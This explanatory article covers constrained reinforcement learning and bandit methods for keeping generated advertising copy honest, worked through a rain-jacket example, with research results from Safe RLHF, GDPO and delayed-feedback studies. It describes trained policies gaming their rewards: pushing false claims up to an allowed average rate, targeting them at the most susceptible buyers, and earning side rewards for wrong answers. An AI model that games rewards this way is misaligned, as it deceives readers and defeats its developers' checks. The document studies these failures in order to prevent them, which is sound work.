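The shop's owner will struggle to say how many click points a false claim is worth, but can more easily say how many false claims the shop will tolerate. The task then becomes to maximise clicks within that limit. Wang and colleagues state the ideal version of Baidu's task in the same way, as maximising conversions subject to minimum levels of quality and diversity.

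*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the classical method for such problems to training language models with human feedback. The goal was a model that is as helpful as possible while never giving a harmful answer to any prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible answer, so the paper limits the average harm instead. This makes the problem mathematically workable, but the same kind of limit on dishonesty would allow some dishonest answers as long as the average stayed low.

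The jacket is small enough to do the derivation by hand. Let p be the share of showings in which the policy writes B, and suppose the shop allows at most 10% of messages to be false. The average click rate is 3.4 + 0.8p, and the limit is p ≤ 0.1. Now introduce a *multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that software adjusts, and write

L(p, λ) = 3.4 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.1), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier λ to lower it. If p is above 0.1, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound. If p is below 0.1, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the click rate. Maximizing L against the worst-case λ therefore means finding the policy with the most clicks among those that respect the limit, which is the original problem.

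The practical method reverses the order: hold λ still, find the best policy, then adjust λ.

- When λ is below 0.8, the best policy always writes B, and L = 4.2 − 0.9λ.
- When λ is above 0.8, the best policy always writes A, and L = 3.4 + 0.1λ.

The two lines meet at λ = 0.8, where L is 3.48. A policy that writes B exactly 10% of the time also has a click rate of 3.48, so the reversed problem has the same answer as the original. The main advantage over a fixed weight is that the multiplier adjusts automatically to keep B at 10%. In the sale week, it would rise to 1.2.

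Reversing the order is not always valid. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence if some policy stays strictly below the limit. Here, always writing A meets this condition, since 0% is below the 10% limit. With a limit of zero, the condition fails because no policy can make fewer than zero false claims.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of the method for models that also handle images, writes out the adjustment:

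ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − limit)

Here α is a step size. If λ is 0.5, α is 1 and the policy writes B 30% of the time, the new λ is 0.5 × e^0.1, or about 0.55. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, and the software uses a moving average of the cost so that one odd batch does not change λ too much. This is harder with live clicks, because the results arrive late and are very noisy.

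With only two texts and no KL penalty, the policy would switch between all A and all B each time λ crossed 0.8, so it would meet the limit only on average over time. With the penalty, the policy changes gradually as λ changes, and at β = 0.5, a λ of about 1.55 holds B steady at 10%.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and ran three rounds of training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human labellers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The drop can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because the team also collected new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. For a more direct comparison, they replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and used GPT-4 as the judge. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal at the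 expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier. The team tried only seven values across a wide range, so a better-chosen weight might have closed some of the gap.

Dai and colleagues found that labellers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A shop should likewise ask its labellers about honesty and voice in separate questions. Dai and colleagues also thought their trained model still warranted checks before and after it writes.

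### Limits on the average and limits on every text

Under the 10% limit, the best policy sends B 10% of the time and gets clicks 3.48% of the time. Over a million showings, 100,000 people see a false promise and the shop gets 800 more clicks than it would with a policy that never sends B. An average limit allows false promises up to a set rate, and training pushes the policy up to that rate. A policy that starts out sending B 2% of the time will learn to send it 10% of the time, because sending it less often gets fewer clicks.

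The policy will also learn to use its allowance of false messages where they gain the most clicks. Suppose one visitor in ten arrives after searching for a storm jacket, and these visitors click on B 8% of the time and on A 3.4% of the time. The most profitable policy within the limit shows B to all of them, so the false message reaches only people who expect to be out in a storm. The overall click rate rises to nearly 3.9%, while the share of false messages stays at exactly 10%.

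Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a related fault that they call safety compensation. In Safe RLHF, a harmful answer has a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. If one answer costs −10 and another costs 5, the average is −2.5, so the pair passes even though the second answer is unsafe. The shop avoids this version of the fault by counting false claims, because a count can't go below zero. A shop that used a learned cost score instead could let very bland advertisements offset dishonest ones.

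Their remedy replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe text can't offset the cost of an unsafe one. The training step sorts each batch into safe and unsafe texts. It updates on helpfulness alone for the safe texts, and on helpfulness minus a weighted cost for the unsafe ones. The weight rises with every violation, up to a ceiling that the developer sets, and never falls. The ceiling is needed because, under a KL penalty, no finite weight reduces B's share to zero, so the weight would otherwise keep growing.

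Peng and colleagues began one experiment with a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with an average limit left it about as unsafe as before, whereas training with the per-text penalty cut the number of unsafe answers. They also compared finished models:

| Share of safe answers | Safe RLHF | Per-text penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, scored by the training cost model | 90.58% | 96.08% |
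| Alpaca-7B, scored by GPT-4 | 51.16% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, scored by the training cost model | 76.74% | 91.46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, scored by GPT-4 | 45.91% | 68.60% |

GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the per-text penalty did better under both judges, and its average helpfulness score was higher than Safe RLHF's for both models. But GPT-4 found many more unsafe answers than the cost model did, so a per-text rule in the formula reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

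The shop can therefore use an average limit for voice, where a very on-brand advertisement can make up for a slightly off-brand one. Honesty needs a limit on every text, because the buyer who reads B gets no benefit from the nine honest messages that other people saw.

### What later work changed

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit, because a policy can pass on the training prompts partly by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the model has to pass before anyone uses it. Their method, HC-RLHF, runs as follows:

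1. Set aside part of the prompts.
2. Train on the rest with a multiplier, but against a stricter limit. The average cost plus a safety margin has to stay under the threshold, and the margin grows with the spread of the costs.
3. Have the trained model answer the prompts set aside, and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound is under the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

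In the jacket example, the limit is 10%, the final test has 1,000 texts and the confidence level is 90%. If 85 texts are false, the upper bound is 8.5% plus about 1.1 points, or 9.6%, and the policy passes. If 95 are false, the bound is 10.7% and the policy fails, even though the observed rate of 9.5% is under the limit.

The guarantee is that the method will release a model that exceeds the cost limit no more often than the user allows, here one time in ten. It covers only the average cost, as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. If the judge misses "Tested in heavy rain", the guarantee doesn't cover that claim. In 30 trials on a small model, Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures, which fits the theory but would also be unsurprising if the true failure rate were as high as 9%. Every candidate passed the final test, so these trials never tested the method's refusal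 to release a model that fails. In a comparison at five cost limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five, but each method had only one run per limit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go back to a fixed weight but apply it only to the excess over the limit. For the jacket, their objective would be

3.4 + 0.8p − λ × max(p − 0.1, 0)

With any λ above 0.8, the best choice is exactly p = 0.1. Setting λ to 2 would also cover the sale week. The weight no longer needs tuning, because its exact size does not change the answer once it is large enough. In theory, this removes both the sensitivity of a simple fixed penalty and the swings of an adjusted multiplier.

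Their theorem guarantees that a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average violation within ε of the limit, provided that rewards never exceed R and the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Click rates meet the second condition because they are never negative. With a top click rate of 4.2 points and a tolerance of one percentage point on the share of false messages, the theorem gives a weight of 420. The jacket example needs only a little over 0.8, so this bound is far higher than necessary there. The developers themselves used a moderate weight that they chose by experiment. When they fixed it at 30, every answer scored as safe, but many harmless answers became much less helpful.

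Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each answer. It therefore still allows some lying, and the best jacket policy still sends B to one person in ten. They also offer a version that applies to each text when the model writes. It generates several candidates, subtracts a heavy penalty from the score of any that exceeds the limit, and picks the one with the highest score. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the chosen one can exceed it only slightly. With ten candidates, over 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF.

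People who compared answers from the two methods on 1,172 prompts preferred the new one for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. This doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty, because the team also replaced the cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from pairs in which one answer is more harmful than the other. If both are harmless, the pairwise training still pushes one of them towards the unsafe side. In a worked example, Pandit and colleagues show that this pressure can outweigh the label "safe" with as few as five answers to rank. Their replacement learns instead from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. In advertising, comparisons suit brand voice, because one text can be closer to it than another, but each claim has to be judged honest or dishonest on its own.

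*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO pursues the constrained goal through supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during generation.

### Gates

A *gate* gives no reward for performance unless the text passes a check:

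reward = click rate if the text has no false claims and a voice score of at least 0.7, otherwise 0

A earns 3.4, and B and C earn nothing. B still earns nothing in the sale week, and would even at a click rate of 40%. A duty to the reader requires this behaviour, which neither a fixed penalty nor an average limit provides.

Some evidence for strict gates comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *H²R* (2026), a correct answer earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for good intermediate work, and a wrong answer earns nothing however good its working looks. The experimenters compared this hard gate with a softened one and with none:

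| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers that still scored highly for their working |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The test used one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of problem, but the pattern is what one would expect: whenever a model can earn side rewards for a wrong answer, some of the training goes toward earning them.

A soft gate multiplies a reward by a measure of how correct the answer is. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, the side rewards for things like grounding and low cost originally counted whether or not the answer was right. The fix was to multiply them by f × σ(f), where f measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the correct one and σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a wholly wrong answer, 0.05 at f = 0.1 and 0.47 at f = 0.7, so the side rewards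 count for more as the answer improves.

That design makes sense when partial success has some value, but applied to honesty, it again lets the system trade honesty for clicks. Suppose the shop multiplies the click rate by the judge's probability that the text is honest, and the judge gives A 0.96. A then scores 3.26. If "Tested in heavy rain" gets as many clicks as B and the judge gives it 0.85, it scores 3.57 and wins, even though the judge is less sure that it is honest.

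Hard gates have their own weaknesses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that when the main reward is yes or no, multiplying by it and gating on it are mathematically the same. When the main reward is a graded score, hard gates at various thresholds did worse than multiplication and made the answers too short. The apparent conflict with *H²R* disappears if a hard gate needs a check that is itself a clear yes or no. A verdict on a factual claim is close to that, but a voice score is not, because 0.69 and 0.71 may differ only by noise. For voice, the shop could soften the floor by multiplying clicks by voice/0.7 whenever the score is under 0.7. C's reward would then be about 1.1, still well below A's, and a text at 0.69 would lose less than 2% of its reward.

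A hard gate can also leave the learner with nothing to learn from. If nine drafts in ten fail, all eight drafts in a group for the same product will get the same score, zero, 43% of the time. The gate gives a zero even to an honest text that the judge wrongly flags, whereas a small penalty would lower its score only slightly.

It helps if the model can follow the rules and still earn a good reward. OpenAI's training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and again for helpfulness. The helpfulness score counts both direct help and indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for, so the model can still earn reward when a full direct answer would score badly on safety. A jacket policy needs a similar option. If "Keeps off a shower" passes the check and sells reasonably well, the policy can switch to it when the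 storm claim stops earning reward.

### A strict order of priorities

A strict order compares two texts on the most important demand first and moves to the next only if they tie. For the jacket, the text with fewer false claims wins. If both have the same number, a text that clears the voice floor beats one that doesn't. If they tie on that too, the text with the higher click rate wins. This ranks A first, then C, then B, in any week.

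This resembles a gate, but it still separates texts that fail. A gate gives zero to a draft with one false claim and zero to a draft with three, while a strict order prefers the first, so the policy can work its way towards honesty even when none of its drafts is honest yet. The shop can write the order as a single reward:

- Start with minus the number of false claims.
- If there are none, add 1 for clearing the voice floor.
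- If the text has passed both checks, add the click rate as a fraction between 0 and 1.

A scores 1.034, C scores 0, B scores −1, and a text with three false claims scores −3. A text can't outscore one that ranks higher on honesty or voice, however high its click rate.

The higher-ranked demands have to be counts or pass-or-fail checks. If the shop ranked the raw voice score above clicks, a gain of 0.01 in voice would outweigh a doubling of sales.

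The best evidence for ordering comes from *GDPO*, a 2026 study from the chipmaker NVIDIA by Liu, Dong and colleagues. They trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the models learned it first, at the expense of accuracy. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On a set of hard competition problems, it changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

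They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. On the same problems, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own training method and from 50.2% to 53.3% with the standard one. More answers exceeded the length limit, as one would expect when correctness takes priority over length. Adjusting the length weight also now had a gradual effect, as a developer would want. In advertising, avoiding capitals and exclamation marks is probably much easier to learn than avoiding false impressions, so an agency that simply adds the two rewards together may get a policy that learns the brand voice early but continues to create false impressions.

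### Adding rewards before normalising them

A carefully designed reward can still lose its meaning inside the training algorithm. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a popular way to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts, and each text receives a learning signal called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

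The update makes texts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. When there are several rewards, developers commonly add them up and then apply this formula to the total.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two texts, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. For the shop, the rewards could be for honesty and voice. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are halved, but the advantages are the same. The policy therefore learns no more from a text that beats its rival on both honesty and voice than from one that beats it on only one.

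Their remedy, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds up the results:

| Totals of the two texts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

A last step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not inflate the updates.

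By the same arithmetic, when a group contains only A and B, GRPO gives B an advantage of −0.71 whether the penalty weight is 1 or 100. At a weight of 0.79, just below the switching point, B's total beats A's by a hundredth of a point, and B gets the full +0.71. So a difference that is pure noise can produce a full-strength update. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem: when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum varies little, and dividing by that small variation magnifies the noise. It also identifies a second problem, that the reward with the largest scale dominates the total.

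*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to graded scores. It proves that once the other texts in a group are fixed, GRPO treats any two texts with the same total score identically, however different their component scores. GRPO would treat an advertisement that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for voice the same as one with the scores reversed.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Over five runs, a small model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO also usually did better on the mathematics tests, though GRPO was slightly ahead on a few. An apparently simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, produced a model that never used the right format. The methods are still changing. *CorrGRPO*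 (2026) proposes a normalisation that accounts for correlations between rewards, and describes it as compatible with GDPO but doesn't promise that it will improve on GDPO in every case.

GDPO does not put honesty first, however. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards. The jacket shows how much this can matter. Add a fourth text, D, which reads "Keeps off a shower, fits in a pocket", with no false claims and a click rate of 3.6%. Suppose the policy has written A, D and B for the same prompt, and all three clear the voice floor. These are the advantages before the final rescaling:

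| Text | Click rate | Strict order as one number, then GRPO | Honesty and clicks normalised separately | The same, with clicks counted only for honest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4% | 0.577 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| D | 3.6% | 0.578 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| B | 4.2% | −1.155 | −0.03 | −2.31 |

Writing the strict order as one number puts B firmly last, but the step for honesty is so large that clicks barely affect the score, and the policy learns almost nothing about which honest text sells better. Normalising honesty and clicks separately restores that difference, but it ranks B above A because B's lead in clicks outweighs its failure on honesty. Counting clicks only for honest texts corrects the ranking and keeps a visible gap between A and D, so the shop needs both this gate and the separate normalisation.

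Separate normalisation also makes rare violations count heavily. If nine texts in a group of ten pass the honesty check and one fails, the failing text gets an honesty advantage of −2.85, while each of the others gets about +0.3. This helps when the judge is right. But if most of the flags are false alarms, as they can be in live use, the policy's strongest training signals will come mostly from the judge's mistakes.

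### Matching each demand to a form

Required disclosures are the easiest rules to gate because the check is nearly mechanical. For example, an advertisement that gives the jacket's price must also give the €9 delivery charge. A policy under this gate may learn to stop mentioning the price, which is acceptable unless the shop wants the price shown. In that case, software can add a fixed line, "€49 plus €9 delivery", so that the policy can't leave it out.

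The objective needs both a minimum and a maximum length. Ye and colleagues trained models to describe images and rewarded both accuracy and coverage. A model can raise its coverage by writing too much, or its accuracy by writing too little. A penalty proportional to the distance from a reference length risked pulling the model to that length too early in training, so they set a range around the reference length and gave the reward for good language only to descriptions within that range. For ads, the platform usually sets the upper limit.

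| Demand | Suitable form | Rule for the jacket | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Gate on clicks, with the number of violations ranked first | Any unsupported or contradicted claim, stated or implied, cancels the reward for clicks, and two are worse than one | No click rate should be able to buy a false claim |
| Required disclosures | Gate, or a fixed line that software adds | A price without the delivery charge earns nothing | The check is a clear yes or no |
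| Voice | Soft floor with a small weight above it, or a limit on the average | Reward shrinks below 0.7, with a small bonus for higher scores | The shop may trade voice for sales, and small differences in score are mostly noise |
| Length | Band with a lower and an upper limit | No reward for voice outside three to ten words | A limit on one side pushes texts towards the other extreme |

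## Running the constrained system on live feedback

A system whose objective works on logged data can still break its limits when it learns from real customers, because it has to show them texts before it has any data on how they will react.

The shop can avoid part of this risk. A judge compares each text with the fact sheet before anyone sees it, so the shop never has to send "Stays dry in any storm" to find out that it is false. Other harms appear only after a text is sent. Suppose the shop e-mails a new text, E: "You still haven't bought our pocket-sized rain jacket". It makes no false claim, and it gets full marks on the voice checklist because the checklist doesn't cover nagging. 4.0% of recipients click, against 3.4% for A. But 6% unsubscribe, against 1% for A, and the shop can't know that until it has sent E to several hundred people.

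The usual model for this problem is a contextual bandit with a second signal. For each e-mail, the learner receives the context, picks a text, and records whether the recipient clicks and whether they unsubscribe. It estimates each text's reward (clicks) and violation rate (unsubscribes), and tries to maximize clicks while keeping the average unsubscribe rate within 2%. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), research on safe exploration mostly either limits a separate signal, as here, or sets the limit on the reward itself, for example by requiring it to stay above a baseline.

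### Staying close to a trusted baseline

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who wants to experiment with a company's landing page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The paper's algorithm treats the existing page as the default. Each showing of the default earns more than the required 90%, and the surplus goes into a budget. The algorithm tries another page only if the budget would cover the worst plausible result.

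With A as the default, 1,000 e-mails bring 34 clicks, 3.4 more than the required 30.6. A new text might get no clicks, so sending it 1,000 times could use up 30.6 clicks of surplus. To build up that surplus, the shop would first have to send A 9,000 times. As results come in, the lowest plausible click rate for the new text rises, and further tests require less surplus.

With high probability, the guarantee holds at every moment, but it applies to the total so far, not to each e-mail. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to use context and proves that the extra loss from caution stays below a fixed amount however long the system runs.

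The baseline is weak for this purpose because it protects clicks. B gets more clicks than A, so a conservative bandit would adopt B and its budget would keep growing. To protect readers, the shop would need a baseline for something else, such as the share of subscribers who stay. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) allows a separate measure of this kind and applies the baseline rule to each round instead of to the running total.

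### Choosing on a pessimistic estimate

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, present algorithms that assume an option's reward and cost are both as high as the data allow. This optimism about reward encourages the algorithms to try uncertain options, while the pessimism about cost limits this exploration. One of their examples is an app that sends notifications, where the reward is engagement and the cost depends on the chance that someone opts out.

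When there are only a few options, the algorithm can mix an uncertain one with a safe one so that the pessimistic average stays within the limit. Suppose the shop knows that A loses 1% of recipients, and it wants to try a new text:

| Evidence on the new text | Highest plausible unsubscribe rate (95% bound) | Largest share of e-mails it can have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| 2 of 200 recipients left | 3.1% | 48% |
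| 10 of 1,000 recipients left | 1.7% | 100% |

Before there is any evidence about the new text, sending it in 1% of e-mails gives a pessimistic estimate of about 2% of recipients lost on average. With high probability, the expected share of recipients lost stays within the limit in every round, including the first. For this to work, the shop must already have an option it knows is safe, and the system learns faster when that option is safer. If A, the safe option here, lost 1.9% of recipients, the new text could start with only 0.1% of e-mails.

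If the limit is zero, as it should be for false claims, the system can't mix in anything uncertain. The shop then has to determine whether a message breaks the rule before sending it, which is what a gate does.

Even under a limit on expected cost, the actual cost can exceed the limit by chance. At an expected rate of 2%, there is about a 44% chance that more than 20 people out of 1,000 will leave. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) instead keep the actual cost within the limit with a probability that the user chooses. To be 95% sure of losing no more than 20 people in 1,000, the shop would have to aim for an expected rate of about 1.4%. Their proofs cover choices of amount, such as a drug dose, where a larger amount makes the result both worse on average and less predictable. The number of e-mails to send one person is such a choice, but the wording is not.

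### Total budgets and long-run limits

Some limits apply to a whole campaign. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), each resource has a fixed total budget, and the learner stops as soon as one runs out. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) adds contexts. If the shop allows 2,000 unsubscribes for 100,000 e-mails and sends E to everyone, the budget runs out after about 33,000 e-mails. The learner can use the whole budget in the first week. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) studies a learner that continues after the budget runs out and bounds how far it exceeds the budget.

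Online optimisation with long-term constraints is looser still. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) requires the learner to meet its constraints only over the long run, so individual rounds may break them. Researchers judge such methods by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best fixed policy that obeys the constraints, and *cumulative violation*, the total amount by which the learner exceeds them.

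According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), the early results bounded regret by a multiple of T^(1/2) and violation by a multiple of T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the violation bound allows a total of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds (0.10 per round) and about 32,000 after a million (0.03 per round). *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lowers the violation bound to roughly the square root of the time elapsed, and its bound holds at every round instead of only at the end.

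In many of these totals, rounds below the limit cancel out rounds above it. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, give the example of a cost that alternates between slightly above and slightly below the limit, so the total stays near zero although half the rounds exceed the limit. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, avoid this by adding up only the amounts over the limit.

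| Approach | What it limits | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandit | Loss of reward compared with a baseline | At every moment, for the total so far |
| Pessimistic bandit | Expected violation rate | In every round, with high probability |
| Realised-cost bandit | Violations that actually occur | In every round, with a chosen probability |
| Total budget with a hard stop | Violations over the whole run | For the total, whenever they occur |
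| Long-term constraints | Total excess over the limit | Only on average over time |

### A multiplier over fourteen weeks

The multiplier λ, the penalty weight that software adjusts, can also run on live results. In its plainest form, the update is

new λ = old λ + step × (observed rate − limit)

and λ never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 2%, the step is 0.05 per percentage point and λ starts at zero. The shop sends A and E equally often in the first week, so 3.5% of recipients unsubscribe, and λ rises by 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.

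E leads A by 0.6 points on clicks, but its unsubscribes are 5 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 and a starting model that writes both equally often, E's best share is 1 / (1 + e^(10λ − 1.2)). We assume the policy then moves halfway towards that share each week.

| Week | Share of E | Unsubscribe rate | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 56% | 3.8% | 0.16 |
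| 3 | 47% | 3.4% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 36% | 2.8% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 27% | 2.3% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 21% | 2.1% | 0.29 |
| 7 | 18% | 1.9% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 17% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 14 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.26 |

The unsubscribe rate rises before the penalty takes effect, and it stays over the limit for six weeks. λ then overshoots the required 0.26, so the policy sends E less often than the limit allows until about week 14.

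The formula also gives the number of extra people who leave. Each update adds the step times that week's excess to λ, so λ can reach 0.26 only after the excesses add up to 0.26 / 0.05, or 5.2 percentage points. At 1,000 e-mails a week, that is 52 people over the limit. The first six weeks account for 59, and later weeks under the limit offset seven of them. A larger step reduces the total but makes λ swing more and react more to noise. With 1,000 e-mails, a true rate of 2% will often show up as 1.6% or 2.4%. Estimating λ from earlier campaigns and starting near 0.26 is better because it avoids most of the excess.

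Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, argue that overshoot and oscillation are inherent in this kind of update because it reacts only to the accumulated excess. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing. In simulated robot tasks, these terms damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations.

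*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) drops the accumulated total. In each round, its method estimates how much each option would count toward the limit. It sets the weight to zero if the planned mix of options is within the limit, and otherwise to the smallest value that brings the mix back within it. The paper compares this method with two accumulating methods at choosing controllers for a simulated drone and a simulated building. Violations were 6 to 9 times lower with the new method. On the drone task, it settled within 1,000 episodes, while the accumulating weights took about 10,000, and more than half of their violations occurred in that time.

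The constrained system still exceeds the limit while it learns the costs, and it needs a sensible cap on the weight. In the building test, the right weight was 0.31. With the cap at 0.1, discomfort stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run.

### When the harm shows up weeks later

Clicks arrive within minutes, but someone may put up with two or three more e-mails before unsubscribing, and returns and complaints can take weeks. Until then the learner's feedback is mainly clicks, which favour E.

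Suppose each week's unsubscribe count in the example above arrives three weeks late. λ stays at zero until the end of week 4, by which time the rate has reached 4.7%. The rate is over the limit for seven weeks, and in that time 134 more people unsubscribe than the limit allows, compared with 59 without the delay. λ then keeps rising after the rate has fallen back under the limit, because the reports from those weeks are still arriving. It reaches 0.67, E almost disappears, and in week 23 the rate exceeds the limit again. A shop with delayed reports needs a smaller step or a better starting value, preferably both.

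The simplest way to handle the delay is to wait for the full outcome, but this slows learning. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied bandits that choose marketing messages for Thumbtack, a US services marketplace. In their simulations, the learner received no outcomes until the delay had passed, and with a 14-day delay it had not converged after 60 days. More traffic makes smaller differences detectable but does not make outcomes arrive sooner.

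Another response is to learn from a fast substitute, or *surrogate*. Thumbtack used a same-day signal as a surrogate for conversion within 30 days. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert. But across the five messages, those that drew the signal more often tended to convert worse (a correlation of about −0.8), so the bandit was learning to prefer the messages that converted worst. Five messages are too few to prove much, but Lee and colleagues also built a simulation with the same problem. In it, the surrogate correlated well with the goal across users (0.77), but a policy that maximised the surrogate did 50% worse than choosing at random.

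The jacket shop could easily have this problem. Suppose one click in ten leads to an order, and buyers return 10% of the jackets sold through A and 40% of those sold through B. Per 10,000 showings, B brings 42 orders and A brings 34, but buyers keep only about 25 jackets from B and 31 from A. People who click are still far more likely to keep a jacket than people who don't, so a check across individual users would make clicks look like a valid surrogate when they aren't. The shop has to compare results between texts instead, and repeat the comparison as texts and audiences change.

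*DMRL* (2026), a study of advertising recommendations, describes two ways to correct for delayed feedback. One adjusts early labels that are not yet final. For example, if 40% of the people who will eventually unsubscribe do so in the first week, 8 unsubscribes that week suggest 20 in total.

Purchases with refunds are harder to correct, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* with data from Alibaba's shopping app Taobao. A click counts as a failure until the purchase arrives, and a purchase counts as a success until the refund arrives, so the two delays bias the count in opposite directions. Their method predicts purchases and refunds separately, reweights the early labels of each and corrects them when late events arrive. They also found that users with high refund rates tended to ask for refunds sooner. If misled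 buyers do the same, a single correction factor for all texts would overestimate final refunds for the misleading texts and underestimate them for the rest. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, describe how to update the prediction model with late outcomes without fully retraining it.

The other repair predicts the final outcome from everything seen so far and tracks how uncertain that prediction is. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applied this at Spotify, where the goal was listening over the 60 days after someone discovers a podcast. In simulations on real listening data, a learner that used only whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices. One that waited 60 days did no better until the full results began to arrive. One that updated its prediction daily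 did almost as well as a learner that received the final outcome immediately.

A live test compared daily prediction with a control system that waited for full 60-day results. Daily prediction raised long-term listening per recommendation by more than 50% for newly released podcasts and by around 7% to 10% for all podcasts in that part of the app.

The success depended on complete records of older podcasts, to which Zhang and colleagues had fitted their model. When they replaced what it had learned from those records with an uninformative starting point, the model did about as well as simply waiting. A shop can fit the same kind of model to past campaigns, but if none of them nagged people, the model will have little information about how readers react to E. The pessimistic rule is safer for a new kind of text. If the shop sends 10,000 e-mails a week and holds the text at its 1% starting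 share, about 300 people receive it before the first three-week results are complete.

### When the facts change under the learner

Click rates change with the season, the weather and the hour. Luo and colleagues found that purchase rates on Taobao fell sharply late at night, so a text that runs mostly at night will look worse than it is unless the context includes the time. Sarkar and Sinha's method allows the mix of contexts to change in any way, but it assumes that the same text in the same context always has the same average reward and cost. That assumption fails if readers get tired of a text or the jacket changes.

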